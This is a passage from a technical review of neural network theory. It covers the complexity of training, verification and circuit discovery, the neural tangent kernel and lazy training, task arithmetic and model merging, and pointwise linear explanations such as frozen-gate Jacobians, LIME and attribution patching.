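The method fails with a second output because each hidden neuron then has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can fix the size of only one. The other still multiplies the incoming weights, so the equations contain products of unknown weights even when we know every gate. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that training fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and only two inputs is NP-complete with one output and ∃ℝ-complete with two. In their construction, the slopes of the flat pieces of the network's graph represent the unknowns. Training points where several pieces overlap enforce additions, and the two outputs, which must share most of their folds, enforce multiplications. Some of the resulting datasets consist of rational numbers but require irrational weights for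 an exact fit.

Exact training may be even harder with smooth activation functions. One example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function built from the exponential. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, showed that an algorithm for the exact training problem with sigmoid activations exists only if one exists for a then unsolved problem about exponentials posed by Alfred Tarski. For sine activations, no algorithm can solve the training problem in every case.

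### Verifying a trained network

After training, researchers can ask what the network does over a whole region of inputs. An engineer might want proof that no small change to an image alters its classification. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that shows why testing a few inputs is not enough:

0.24·max(0.33x + 0.2y, 0) + 0.84·max(−0.1x + 1.13y, 0) + 0.97·max(1.03x − 1.03y, 0) + 0.07

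It gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to compute roughly the larger of its two inputs. But for (−4, −9), where the larger input is −4, it gives 5.07. Changing the inputs from (4, 9) to (−4, −9) switches all three gates.

If we fix whether each ReLU is on or off, the network is affine. Checking whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output is then a linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time. Three ReLUs require at most eight such programmes, and k ReLUs may require as many as 2ᵏ. A network with only identity activations needs one.

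In general, there is probably no way round the search. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, repairing gaps in earlier proofs, and that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) with one hidden layer and one output. The subset-sum problem shows how so small a network can be hard to verify. Two ReLUs can compute

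max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0),

which is the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1, so the two ReLUs can do the work of the equation x² = x. Let a network add up these distances for n inputs, and allow only inputs between 0 and 1 with a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = T. Its output can reach n/2 exactly when some of the numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to T.

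### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers who want to understand a behaviour often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search for networks made of MLP layers. Deciding whether there is a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit involves a search through the inputs, so the problem moves to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. Under standard assumptions, efficient algorithms also cannot reliably find a circuit close to the minimum size.

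An easier goal is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one for a single input. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Even a circuit that breaks when any one part is removed can be larger than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. In simplified form, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct.

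Hadad and colleagues also measured how much time proof adds to the search for circuits in small image classifiers. They removed components one at a time, keeping each removal if the remaining circuit's outputs stayed close to the full network's. One version of the search checked this on sampled inputs and took less than a second. Between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits it found, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout a small region around those inputs. The other version used a verifier to prove closeness over the whole region before each removal. All of its circuits stayed close throughout the region and had only slightly more components, but the search took between 3 and 50 minutes. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

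### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with size, and most of their practical implications depend on P ≠ NP or similar conjectures. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The hardest cases in the proofs are deliberately constructed, and programs that solve NP-complete problems often succeed on large practical examples.

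Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has no general guarantee of success, yet it finds useful weights for networks with billions of them. The hardness theorems concern finding the exact minimum, which practical training doesn't need. Abrahamsen and colleagues did not know whether getting within a small margin of that minimum is also hard, and they point out that real training uses 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Extra size also helps. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit them exactly, unless two examples contradict each other. In one theory of very wide networks, training is nearly a linear problem.

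Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why gradient descent trains networks better than the standard solvers for NP-complete problems do. ∃ℝ-completeness may explain why those solvers struggle, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds.

The theory looks closer to practice for circuits. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against this. They also suggest that the difference between matching a network on one input and matching it on all inputs partly explains why simplified models can fit familiar data and fail elsewhere. This seems plausible for circuits found by a limited search, but it applies less directly to simplifications made without such a search, such as keeping only a few directions in the attention vectors.

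Hardness is a good reason to approximate when researchers ask about all inputs or all possible circuits, and being tractable may also make a surrogate a better explanation. But hardness is not evidence that the approximation works as the network does. In the subset-sum example with target 100, we can replace each equation x_i² = x_i with the weaker condition that x_i lies between 0 and 1. The problem becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve immediately by taking all of 57, all of 42 and one fourteenth of 14. These add up to 100, even though the original problem has no solution.

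## Evidence from training: networks that are nearly linear in their weights

Finding the best weights for a network is hard in general, but it becomes an ordinary linear problem if we replace the network with its first-order approximation in the weights. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, gradient descent gives almost the same result on the approximation as on the original network. Of Millidge's six explanations for apparent linearity, this one has the most developed theory. But the theory is about linearity in the weights, so even a network that fits it perfectly need not represent concepts as directions in its activations.

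### The linearised network and its kernel

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, θ₀ their values before training, and f(x; θ) the output for input x, which we take to be a single number. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The first-order Taylor expansion at θ₀ gives the linearised network:

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is affine in θ but usually still nonlinear in x, because the gradient is.

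Suppose the training inputs xᵢ have targets yᵢ, and gradient descent reduces half the sum of squared errors in very small steps. The weights then move at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

By the chain rule, the output on any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate

df(x; θ)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but K depends on the weights, so it changes during training.

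In the linearised network the gradients stay at their initial values, so K stays fixed. If e is the list of errors on the training examples, and K now stands for the matrix of kernel values between those examples, then e′ = −Ke. The solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0), and the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error shrinks towards zero.

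### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = uvx shows when the linear approximation works. If it starts with u = v and is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1.1, the weights stay equal and both end at √1.1, or about 1.049.

- From u = v = 1, the tangent is 1 + (u − 1) + (v − 1). At the final weights it gives 1.098, very close to the true output of 1.1.
- From u = v = 0.1, the tangent is 0.01 + 0.1(u − 0.1) + 0.1(v − 0.1). At the same final weights it gives only 0.20.

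The kernel here is (u² + v²)xx′. Training from the larger start increases it by a tenth, from 2xx′ to 2.2xx′, while training from the smaller start multiplies it by 110. If we trained the tangent from the smaller start, it could fit the target only with u = v = 5.55. The real network with those weights gives 30.8.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when the network stays close to its linearisation throughout. For squared error, their test is whether the following number is far below 1:

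κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)².

In the example, κ is 0.05 from the larger start and 54.5 from the smaller one.

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from scale, and that having many weights is only one way to get it. Almost any model becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and we multiply the output by a large enough constant. For instance, if the network 1000(uv − 0.01)x starts from u = v = 0.1, each weight needs to move only to about 0.105, and κ falls to 0.055. The tangent gives 1.07 at the final weights.

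### Why width can make training lazy

Now take many pairs of weights and add up their products:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ)x/√n,

where each weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. Dividing by √n is the standard scaling, because it keeps the initial output at about the same typical size for every n. To change the output at x = 1 by 1, each weight has to move by only about 1/(2√n), since all 2n of them contribute. The tangent omits only the products of two such moves, which add up to at most about 1/(4√n). With n = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.005 and the tangent is wrong by at most 0.0025.

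Jacot and colleagues proved a similar result for deep nonlinear networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights. The kernel then stays constant during training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the difference between such a network and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the layer width n grows, for a fixed dataset, squared error and a small enough step size.

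The result depends on the scaling as well as the width. If we divide the sum by n instead of √n, each weight has to move by about a half to change the output by 1, however many weights there are. Chizat and colleagues note that networks with this scaling have a different infinite-width limit, in which the weights still move.

### Tests on real networks

Lee and colleagues compared real networks with their linearisations during training. One was a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 images. Another was a residual network, an image classifier whose blocks add their outputs to a running total. It had 1,024 channels per layer and was trained on all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In both cases, the network's outputs and loss stayed close to those of its linearisation. The match improved with width and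 worsened with more data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the match could become much worse late in training. Lee and colleagues suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might follow their linearisations during training.

Chizat and colleagues doubted that the most accurate networks stay nearly linear in their weights during training. They trained two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then again with an output multiplier of ten million to force lazy training. Test accuracy fell from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for the ResNet and from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11. However, the lazy networks reached only 55 and 61 per cent on their training images, so part of the gap comes from how slowly their linear problem converges. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4 per cent.

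In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows, rather than relying on a single accuracy figure. They compared a convolutional network trained to distinguish dogs from horses with two kernel models, one using the network's own kernel at the start of training and the other using the infinite-width kernel. In each case, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples.

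| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Network's initial kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels and with step sizes from a tenth of the original to three times the original. With the number of examples fixed, its error first fell as width increased, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. So on this task, the linear limit performs worse than the networks people use.

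Vyas and colleagues also extracted the kernel at different points in training and refitted it to the data. For about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the training set, the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that the kernel improved steadily for most of training. A kernel taken from the end of training and refitted to the same images matched the network's accuracy. A model that is linear in its weights can therefore reproduce the final performance, but only with a kernel produced by nonlinear training. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images still improved more slowly with additional data than the full network did. These experiments covered two image tasks with two classes each, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim the same result for every dataset.

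### What a fixed kernel leaves out

Feature learning means that training changes the quantities a network computes internally to suit the task. In the linearised network, the derivatives in ∇f(x; θ₀) act as the features. The random initial weights fix these features before training, which only changes how much each one contributes to the output. K, which measures how similar two inputs are under these features, also stays fixed.

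Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate another network with three hidden neurons. When the initial weights were small, the neurons turned towards the three directions that the other network used. When the initial weights were large, the neurons barely moved, yet the training error still fell almost to zero. In a version with 100 inputs, the error on new examples grew as the initial weights got larger. The networks could therefore fit the training data well by two quite different mechanisms.

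In their reply, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the usual definition of a feature. They argue that looking at individual hidden neurons can miss a change spread over the whole layer. Jacot and colleagues had already observed that each neuron's change shrinks with width while the collective effect remains significant. When St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks on text, the last hidden layer moved an average total distance of 4.9 with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10.6 with 30,000. They also proved that the similarity between two inputs' hidden vectors, measured by their inner product, changes during training even at infinite width.

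Their experiment shows that the layer as a whole moves, but it doesn't show that individual changes vanish, since the largest change in a single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138. The argument has another limit, which the sum of products above illustrates. At x = 1, the vector of hidden values uᵢ moves a distance of about ½ for any n, but its length is √n, so the change shrinks relative to that length as n grows. The kernel also stays fixed in the infinite-width limit under either definition of a feature. The reply is a good reason not to say that nothing inside a lazy network changes, but it doesn't explain the improving kernels that Vyas and colleagues measured.

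### Finite width and great depth

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which feature learning starts to fade. They trained fully connected networks on small image datasets, measured how much the kernel grew during training relative to its initial size, and estimated how many independent directions it used. As width increased, relative growth began to decline and the number of directions stopped rising at about 500 neurons per layer for pictures of digits and clothing, and at about 1,000 for CIFAR-10, although the two measures did not always change at the same width.

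The corresponding layers in the language model Mistral-7B are 14,336 units wide, but that does not make its training lazy. Nikolaou and colleagues warn that the widths in their experiments do not apply directly to transformers. They also used far less training data than language models do, and Lee and colleagues found that more data makes the linear approximation worse.

Neural networks can learn features even in the limit of infinite size. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) proved this, under technical assumptions, for simple residual networks in which the output is multiplied by 1/n and each block's contribution shrinks with depth. They showed that training approaches a definite limit as width and depth grow, and that the features keep changing in that limit.

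Other theorists now linearise the network around its weights at the end of training. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) use the gradients at the trained weights to bound how much worse a network does on fresh data than on its training data. Their formula includes a curvature correction, which is the average of each training error times the network's second derivative. This correction is zero if the network is affine in its weights and small if the training errors are small. A tangent at the trained weights can therefore be useful even when training has moved the network far from its tangent at the initial weights.

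The initial kernel can also be useful when it does not describe training accurately. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that a task's alignment with this kernel is a good guide to how hard the task is for a network to learn, relative to other tasks. A blog post, *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, speculates about why linear models can predict such broad patterns. Each weight update may mainly affect a small cluster of similar inputs, on which the function being learned is roughly linear. Many of these local problems could then resemble linear regression on average, even if no single linear model described the whole network.

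### Fine-tuning

The linear account is more likely to hold in fine-tuning, where developers take a model already trained on a large dataset and train it further on a small one. The model's outputs are often nearly right when fine-tuning begins, as they were in the two-weight network that started at u = v = 1.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 14 language tasks. Each task was turned into predicting a missing word, so that a model might classify a film review by completing "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". With the tasks in this form, fine-tuning often followed the dynamics of a fixed kernel. This is direct evidence that the models are nearly linear in their weights, but only over the short distance that the weights move during fine-tuning. The kernel is computed from the pre-trained weights, so it already contains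 the features learned in pre-training.

### Adding task vectors

Some of Millidge's evidence came from adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning, which are called task vectors. If the network is linear in its weights over this range, adding the task vectors for tasks A and B to the original weights changes the output by exactly the sum of the changes each would cause alone. But the combined model works on both tasks only if B's task vector also barely changes the output on A's inputs, and vice versa. For example, if f(x) = wx starts with w = 1, and task A needs w = 2 while task B needs w = 3, the task vectors are 1 and 2. Adding both gives w = 4, which is wrong for both tasks.

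Nor does the method require linearity. With positive weights, the network

v₁·max(u₁x, 0) − v₂·max(−u₂x, 0)

multiplies positive inputs by u₁v₁ and negative inputs by u₂v₂. If task A has only positive inputs and task B only negative ones, their task vectors change different weights and combine perfectly. This is true even if every weight starts at 0.1, where the tangent can be badly wrong.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, 2023) calls this kind of separation weight disentanglement and identifies it as the main reason task vectors work in models that combine images and text. The separation arises during pre-training. Fine-tuning a linearised version of the model strengthened it and improved the results. If ordinary fine-tuning were already linear, linearising the model would have made no difference. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis that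 covers the same research, likewise concludes that linear fine-tuning is not the reason adding task vectors works. The success of task vectors is therefore good evidence that tasks affect separate parts of a model's behaviour, but weak evidence that the model is linear in its weights.

### Merging models and the paths between them

Merging two models usually means averaging their weights. If the network is linear in its weights, the merged model's output on every input is the average of the two original outputs. But a merged model can be accurate even when the network is not linear in its weights. For example, the network uvx outputs x when its weights (u, v) are (2, ½) or (½, 2), but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 1.56x. If the task is only to report whether x is positive, the merged model still makes no errors.

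Researchers studying mode connectivity test whether a path through weight space joins two trained networks and keeps the error low throughout. The curve uv = 1 joins (2, ½) to (½, 2) with no error, although the straight line between them leaves the curve. No such path joins (1, 1) to (−1, −1), although both give the output x. Halfway along the straight line between them, the output is zero.

If a network is linear in its weights, its squared error at the midpoint of the straight line between two weight settings cannot exceed the average of the errors at the two ends. A higher error at the midpoint therefore proves that the network is nonlinear in its weights along that line, but a low error does not prove that it is linear, since the task may tolerate large changes in output.

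*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) relates these paths to whether two networks use similar mechanisms. Two networks can use similar mechanisms even when averaging them fails. For example, the networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ only in the sign of their hidden value, but their average, (0, 0), computes a different function. Two networks can also use different mechanisms when every point on the line between them fits the training data equally well. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures an animal's shape and x₂ its background, and the two always agree in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape and (0, 1) only the background, but both they and all the points between them fit the data equally well. Their outputs differ only when an animal's background doesn't match its shape.

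## Linear accounts of a single input

Linearity in the weights describes how training changes a network. Someone who wants to know why a language model completed one sentence as it did has a different problem, because the weights are now constant and the question is how the output depends on this particular input. Researchers answer it with a linear function of the input, or of some internal activation, that agrees with the network in this one case. Four methods of finding such a function are common, and they hold different things fixed:

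- The ordinary Jacobian holds only the weights fixed. It gives the true response to a very small change in the input, including the effect of gates that open or close slightly.
- The frozen-gate or "detached" Jacobian also holds every gate at the value it had on this input.
- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) ignores the network's internal workings. It alters the input in many ways, records the outputs, and fits a linear function to them.
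- Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if a researcher replaced one internal activation and left the rest of the input alone.

### Four lines for one curve

Swish, an activation function that several current language models use, shows how far these accounts can differ. It is x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) acts as a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.731.

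If we freeze the gate, the function becomes the line 0.731x. The true derivative has a second term, because the gate opens further as x grows:

sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928.

The table compares these two lines with two least-squares fits, one over a narrow range of inputs and one over a wide range. These fits are a simplified version of LIME.

| | Slope | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 |
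|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.928 (at x = 1) | 0 | 0.731 | 1.762 |
| Tangent | 0.928 | −0.197 | 0.731 | 1.659 |
| Frozen gate | 0.731 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Line fitted from 0 to 2 | 0.899 | −0.118 | 0.781 | 1.680 |
| Line fitted from −3 to 5 | 0.703 | 0.683 | 1.386 | 2.089 |

Taken at x = 1, the tangent and the frozen gate both reproduce the output exactly at that point. At x = 2, the tangent is 6 per cent too low and the frozen gate 17 per cent too low. When taken at x = −2 instead, the two have slopes of opposite sign. The frozen gate has a slope of 0.119, but the tangent has the true derivative of −0.091, which is negative because Swish is still falling towards its minimum. Reproducing an output exactly therefore does not show that a linear account responds correctly when the input changes.

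The frozen gate is better than the tangent for one purpose, predicting the effect of removing the input altogether. Its line runs through the origin, so its prediction is exact. Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers Swish by 0.731, while the tangent predicts a fall of 0.928.

### Freezing the gates of a language model

For some networks the two Jacobians are the same. The Jacobian of a ReLU network already treats the gates as fixed, so if the network has no added constants, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly. Arcadia Science (2025), a biology research company, traces the use of this property from simple networks through image generators to language models.

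Language models need more work, because their gates vary smoothly. James Golden, an independent researcher, found a way to do it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, starts from the observation that every nonlinear step in many open models has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Freezing A(x) at its value for one sentence leaves a linear step. There are three kinds to freeze:

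- **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden keeps the vector as a variable and treats the divisor as a constant.
- **The MLP block** in Llama 3 computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where W and Z are matrices and ⊗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Golden freezes Swish(Wx), which leaves Zx multiplied by constants.
- **Attention** mixes vectors in proportions that depend on the input. With the proportions frozen, each result is a fixed weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens.

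These models also use no added constants in their linear layers, so the whole network becomes a product and sum of matrices. For a sentence whose tokens have the input vectors x₀, …, x_k, the final activation is

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_kx_k,

with one matrix per token. Each matrix depends on the whole sentence but multiplies only its own token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion parameters, each has 3,072 rows and columns. Golden obtains them by telling the software to ignore the frozen quantities when it computes derivatives. This changes neither the weights nor the output.

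The matrices reproduced the model's final activation with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. Golden applied the method to six model families, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the error is below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

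An error that shrinks as arithmetic precision increases is rounding error. The reconstruction is an algebraic identity that would hold even with random weights, just as a ReLU network would still have affine pieces, so it is not evidence of what training produced. The ordinary Jacobian fails the same test only because the test multiplies it by the input without adding a constant. At x = 1, Swish's derivative times its input is 0.928, and adding the tangent's constant of −0.197 gives the exact output, about 0.731.

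The frozen description is also not unique. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, which depends only on the second input, while freezing x₂ gives 3x₁, which depends only on the first. Both are exact at this point, but they give opposite accounts of which input mattered. The same choice arises in Llama's MLP block, where we could freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish and leave Wx as the variable. More generally, for any nonzero input and any output, infinitely many matrices map the input to the output.

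Golden states that the match holds only at the input for which the matrices were computed. A short distance away, the correct matrices are "extremely different". Golden called the models "locally linear" in the first version of the paper but preferred "pointwise" linear in the later one, which is more accurate. Golden also suggests that the neighbourhood matters less for language models because their inputs are tokens, which take only discrete values. However, people who ask for an explanation often want to know what would have happened with a different word, and the matrices for the original input don't answer that. Normalisation alone is enough to cause this problem, because doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged but doubles the output of the frozen version.

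### What the matrices contain

Training could still affect the structure of the matrices. Golden analysed them by singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction (a right singular vector), multiplies it by a singular value, and places the result along an output direction (a left singular vector). The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero.

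Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.06 means the squares of the other singular values add up to 6 per cent of the square of the largest. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks.

The singular vectors often decode to sensible words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words unrelated to the sentence. Golden also computed such matrices for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers do not decode to intelligible words. From about layer 25 the words concern bridges, exits and highways, and near the end they include "coast", "deck" and "span", as well as the predicted word, "only".

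Part of this result follows from the exact reconstruction. If one nearly rank-one matrix supplies most of the sum, its output direction must lie close to the final activation, which decodes to the predicted word by definition. The secondary directions are more informative because the algebra does not require them to decode to related words. They are also harder to judge, since a reader can find a theme in many lists of eight words.

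Golden also tested the matrices on inputs other than their own. A matrix computed in a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" was applied while the model processed other sentences, and the result was mixed with their usual activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as a sign that the matrices capture real semantic content. However, Golden gives only three such examples, one for each of three models. A matrix dominated by one component also sends almost any input in the same direction, so the effect may be much the same as adding a fixed vector.

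### A hidden linear model in ReLU networks

In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) starts from the same gates and makes the bolder argument that ReLU networks learn an implicit linear model during training and that researchers can recover it afterwards.

The argument begins with an identity. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the diagonal gate matrices of successive layers, a ReLU network computes

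G_L W_L … G₂W₂G₁W₁x.

Multiplying this out gives one term for every path from an input number through one neuron in each layer. Each term is the product of the input number and the gates and weights along the path. The output is a weighted sum of path features, where a path's feature is its input number if all its gates are on and zero otherwise. A network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 21,100 weights, not counting the added constants, but ten million paths.

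As with Golden's reconstruction, this holds for any ReLU network, trained or not. All the nonlinearity is in the gates, which still depend on the input. Satkiewicz hypothesizes that a stable pattern of active paths emerges early in training and that the trained network's gates are a noisy version of it. If so, the network approximates a kernel machine, which transforms its input in a fixed way and then applies a linear function.

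To expose that model, Satkiewicz replaces the hard gates with soft ones when computing the gradient. A soft gate grows with the neuron's input, so paths through barely active neurons contribute less to the gradient, while paths that a single weak neuron would have blocked still contribute. The resulting gradients are called excitation pullbacks. In three image classifiers, five small steps along them added recognisable features of a chosen class to a photograph, whereas ordinary gradients tend to look like noise.

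Critics objected that linear models cannot do what deep networks do, and that much of what is interesting lies in the nonlinear part. Satkiewicz answered that "linear" here means linear after the fixed transformation. This removes the contradiction but weakens the claim, since a flexible enough transformation can make any function linear. The remaining hypothesis is that the transformation settles early and then does not change.

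The other objection was that attractive pictures have misled researchers before. Adebayo and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Satkiewicz replied that the theory gives a reason to trust these pictures, and that the features depend on both the image and the chosen class. But the theory rests on the same hypothesis that the pictures are meant to support. Comparing the hidden model's predictions with the network's on new images would be a more direct test.

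### Lines fitted to altered inputs

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to gates or gradients. To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a linear function to the results, with one coefficient per word. The fit gives more weight to texts with fewer deletions. For images, LIME blanks out patches instead.

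A linear account of a single input can expose crude mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, and LIME showed that the classifier relied on the snow.

The coefficients depend on which alterations the user chooses. In the Swish table, widening the range of inputs lowered the slope from 0.899 to 0.703, and the wide fit was off by 0.655 at the input being explained. LIME itself reduces that error by giving nearby samples more weight, but the user must still decide what counts as near. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features, although its coefficients are proportional to the true slopes when the underlying function is linear.

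A second weakness remains even with every combination of deletions in the sample. Suppose a review contains the words "awful" and "dreadful", and a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. There are four combinations, and the best linear fit with equal weights is

0.25 + 0.5·(awful) + 0.5·(dreadful).

Deleting either word alone does not change the output, but deleting both changes it by 1. A coefficient of 0.5 is a reasonable average of these effects, but the output would not have changed by 0.5 if the reviewer had left out only one word.

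The altered inputs can also be unlike any the model normally receives. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race on real records but switched to an innocuous feature whenever a record looked like one of LIME's artificial samples. LIME then reported the innocuous feature. Ordinary models aren't built to detect artificial samples, but they may still treat a text with half its words missing differently from normal text.

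### Estimating the effect of an internal change

Researchers can also use activation patching to test which internal components affected the output. They run the model on two matched inputs, such as the same sentence with two different names, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Each component requires a separate run, so testing millions of them takes a lot of compute.

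Attribution patching replaces those runs with a tangent. Let M(a) be the output of interest, for instance the difference between two words' scores, as a function of one component's activation a. If the patch would change a by δ, the estimate is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

This method produces estimates for every component from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients. It is meant to predict a change, unlike the frozen-gate Jacobian, so its errors are easy to measure.

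Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the source of those errors. By Taylor's theorem, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature, measured through the whole network, was between 2 and 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier corrections were based on something like the assumption that the curvature comes mainly from the activation function. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which is worse than no correction.

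One proposed check on a linear estimate is to divide the size of its leading error by the size of the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is safe, and a score near 1 means it may be badly wrong. Computing the correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, so the proposal is to apply it only to components with high scores. For large patches, the method splits the change into several steps and corrects each one.

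For example, the Swish function increases by 1.031 from x = 1 to x = 2, while its tangent at x = 1 predicts an increase of 0.928. Adding the second-order correction of 0.151 overshoots but reduces the error from 0.103 to 0.048. The reliability score is 0.151/0.928, or 0.16. Two half-steps, each with its own correction, reduce the error to 0.011. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

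The tangent can be even less accurate for attention. Suppose an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.001. The weight's derivative with respect to the token's score is also about 0.001, so if a patch raises the score by 10, the tangent predicts a new weight of 0.011. The true weight is 0.957. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only after the score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 in this case. Kramár and colleagues reported in 2024 that attribution patching misses the effects of attention saturated in this way.

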